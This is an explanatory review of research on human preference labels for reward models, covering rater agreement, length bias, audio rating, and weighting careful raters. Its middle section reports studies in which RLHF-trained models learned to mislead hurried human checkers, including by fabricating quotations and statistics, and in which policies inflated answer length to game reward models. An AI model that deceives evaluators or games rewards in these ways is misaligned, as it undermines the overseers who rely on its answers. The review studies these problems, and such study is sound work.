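Even experts share some mistakes. In *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of reward models for long-term counseling, three licensed practitioners each judged the same 200 pairs. They chose the intended response 86%, 92% and 94% of the time, and their majority vote chose it 96% of the time. All three agreed on 84% of pairs. These figures imply that all three rejected the intended response on eight pairs, whereas independent mistakes would produce less than one such pair. The practitioners may have been right about those eight, but either way, a fourth would probably not have changed the result.

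Extra raters are also more useful for some pairs than others. Broukhim and colleagues had an AI model rate the responses in each pair. When its two ratings were far apart, a single person matched the full panel's choice 76% to 78% of the time, compared with 49% to 52% when the ratings were close. They suggest using two raters when the AI ratings are far apart and three when they are close. This would save money, but if the AI model and the raters both favor length, the pairs affected by that shared bias may get the fewest raters.

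### Does the preference for length come from skimming?

The audio condition gives a partial answer, because listeners had to play each response to the end at least once. They couldn't skim it or see at a glance which response was longer. Longer responses got higher ratings in both conditions. The effect was 4.9 points for text and 3.5 points for audio, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

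About 70% of the length effect remained when raters heard the responses instead of reading them, which suggests that skimming doesn't explain all of it. Some of the remaining effect may be a reasonable preference for responses with more useful content, and some listeners may have let the recording play without paying attention. In a follow-up where people also heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it, length had almost no effect. But the follow-up had only 45 raters and 30 prompts, and in one of its two versions the reliability of a single rater was just 0.03.

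Listening also took longer than reading, at 136 seconds per comparison against 79, and it changed judgments in ways beyond the effect of length. Listeners and readers chose the same winner for only 53 of 100 prompts, so a developer can't switch to audio and expect the same judgments with less bias.

### From biased labels to longer answers

A slight bias toward length in the labels can become a strong one in the reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this with models that are now very old. In the WebGPT dataset, human raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the scores of a reward model trained on their labels had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

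When the researchers trained a language model to get high scores, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in score remained. The figure was 53% for a dataset labelled by website upvotes and 27% for one labelled with artificial preferences. When they replaced the WebGPT reward model with a simple formula that rewarded length, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, almost as often as with the real reward model (58%).

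Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most pairs and high confidence mainly on those where the longer answer had won. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation between reward and length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. The model had apparently learned very little from those labels besides length.

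Random mistakes may lead to the same result. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed, even though the labels then contained no information about which response was better. The two figures may come from slightly different measures of correlation. Still, they suggest that guessing can both weaken the signal and make scores depend more on length, because the reward model may fall back on length when it can learn nothing else from the labels.

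### Are people with little time easier to mislead after training?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to judging a long transcript in a hurry, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recruited 35 experienced readers to check a model's answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Such a passage takes almost 16 minutes to read at average speed, but the readers had three. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes each to check a program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

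The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer before and after the model's training, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, people's judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's actual accuracy hardly improved. People tried as hard after the training as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). On passages, the trained model often made up convincing quotations or statistics, which are hard to check in three minutes.

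The study by Wen and colleagues doesn't show that hurried raters caused the problem. They limited how long people could spend checking the answers, but the reward models learned from other judgments, some of which had no time limit. They also didn't compare a three-minute limit with a thirty-minute one.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from what remained, and that the reward model never saw the passage at all. They repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to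 chance.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend hiding the passage from the reward model. They say it simulates real supervision, where people don't have time to check a long text. A reward model without the passage resembles a rater who skipped it, so the dispute is relevant to long transcripts. But the model that wrote the answers was also missing most of the passage, so the results don't separate the effects of a poorly informed judge from those of a poorly informed writer.

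Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people or the other two training setups. In the original tests, people in a hurry accepted more wrong answers from those particular models, which is weak evidence that ordinary training would have the same effect.

### Can reward models handle long transcripts?

Even with perfect labels, a reward model can miss faults in a long text. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four models that compare two answers and write out a verdict. With fewer than 1,000 tokens of context, the best model was almost always right on questions about a document. At 4,000 tokens, all four were right less than half the time, and none recovered consistently at longer lengths, up to 128,000 tokens.

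Random guessing would be right half the time, so these results must partly reflect something other than poor judgment. Tang and colleagues found that the models often ignored the required answer format when the input was long. The right answers also came from automatic measures rather than people. Current models would probably do better.

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted false or harmful statements into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and harmless ones at the same place in matching responses. GPT-4o, which writes out a verdict, became less accurate as responses got longer and did worst when the error was in the middle. The accuracy of a reward model that outputs only a score varied less with length, but was higher when the error was near the end. Human raters may also miss faults in the middle of a transcript most often. If so, the labels won't reflect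 some of those faults, and the reward model may overlook similar ones in new conversations.

### Giving careful raters more weight

Finding and dropping careless raters can help more than adding raters. In the guessing example, a developer who dropped every guesser would need to collect 1.7 times as many labels as with careful raters alone, instead of 2.8 times. In the style example, dropping half the skimmers would raise the better conversation's share from 45% to 53%, so the majority would favor it.

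A developer can also keep everyone's labels but count some less. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each label's training loss, with lower weights for inconsistent raters and for items where small changes of wording alter the answer. This would reduce the influence of guessers, but it could miss a rater who always picks the longer conversation, because that rater is consistent. Items with known answers could catch such a rater if the shorter conversation is sometimes the better one.

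The developer can also account for guessing directly in training, by replacing the usual Bradley–Terry probability for each label with Liu and colleagues' formula for raters who pay attention to only some items. In the guessing example, this recovers the true 80% from the observed 68%. It doesn't recover the lost precision, and it fails if inattentive raters follow style instead of guessing.

Weighting judgments by reading time is difficult. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses quick choices as a sign of a strong preference, but for a typical rater the correlation between time and preference strength was only −0.08. A quick choice can also mean that the rater skimmed, and it should then count for less.

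More detailed reading records may be more useful. Chang and colleagues trained language models on preferences predicted partly from mouse and gaze data, and response quality improved almost three times as much as with predictions from the text alone. But they used the records to predict preferences, not to decide whose labels to trust. There seems to be no published test of weighting labels by how much of a transcript the rater read.

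Software can also flag suspicious labels without any information about the raters. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference harmed a reward model, and that reversing their labels helped. Reversing labels could do harm, though, if most raters choose by style. A model trained on their labels would measure the weakest preference in pairs where careful raters chose the plainer conversation, and reversing those labels would remove the best information in the dataset.

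Paying for fewer but more careful judgments may be a better use of the same money. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that many reward models already outperform non-expert raters, and that only the best annotations can improve them further. Reading two 3,000-word transcripts takes one person about 25 minutes. The same money would pay five people to skim them for five minutes each. When the better conversation is the plainer one, the careful reader in the style example picks it 80% of the time, while a majority of the five skimmers picks it 16% of the time. When the better conversation is the showier one, the skimmers pick it 84% of the time, slightly more often than the careful reader. Across both kinds of pair, the skimmers are right only half the time.
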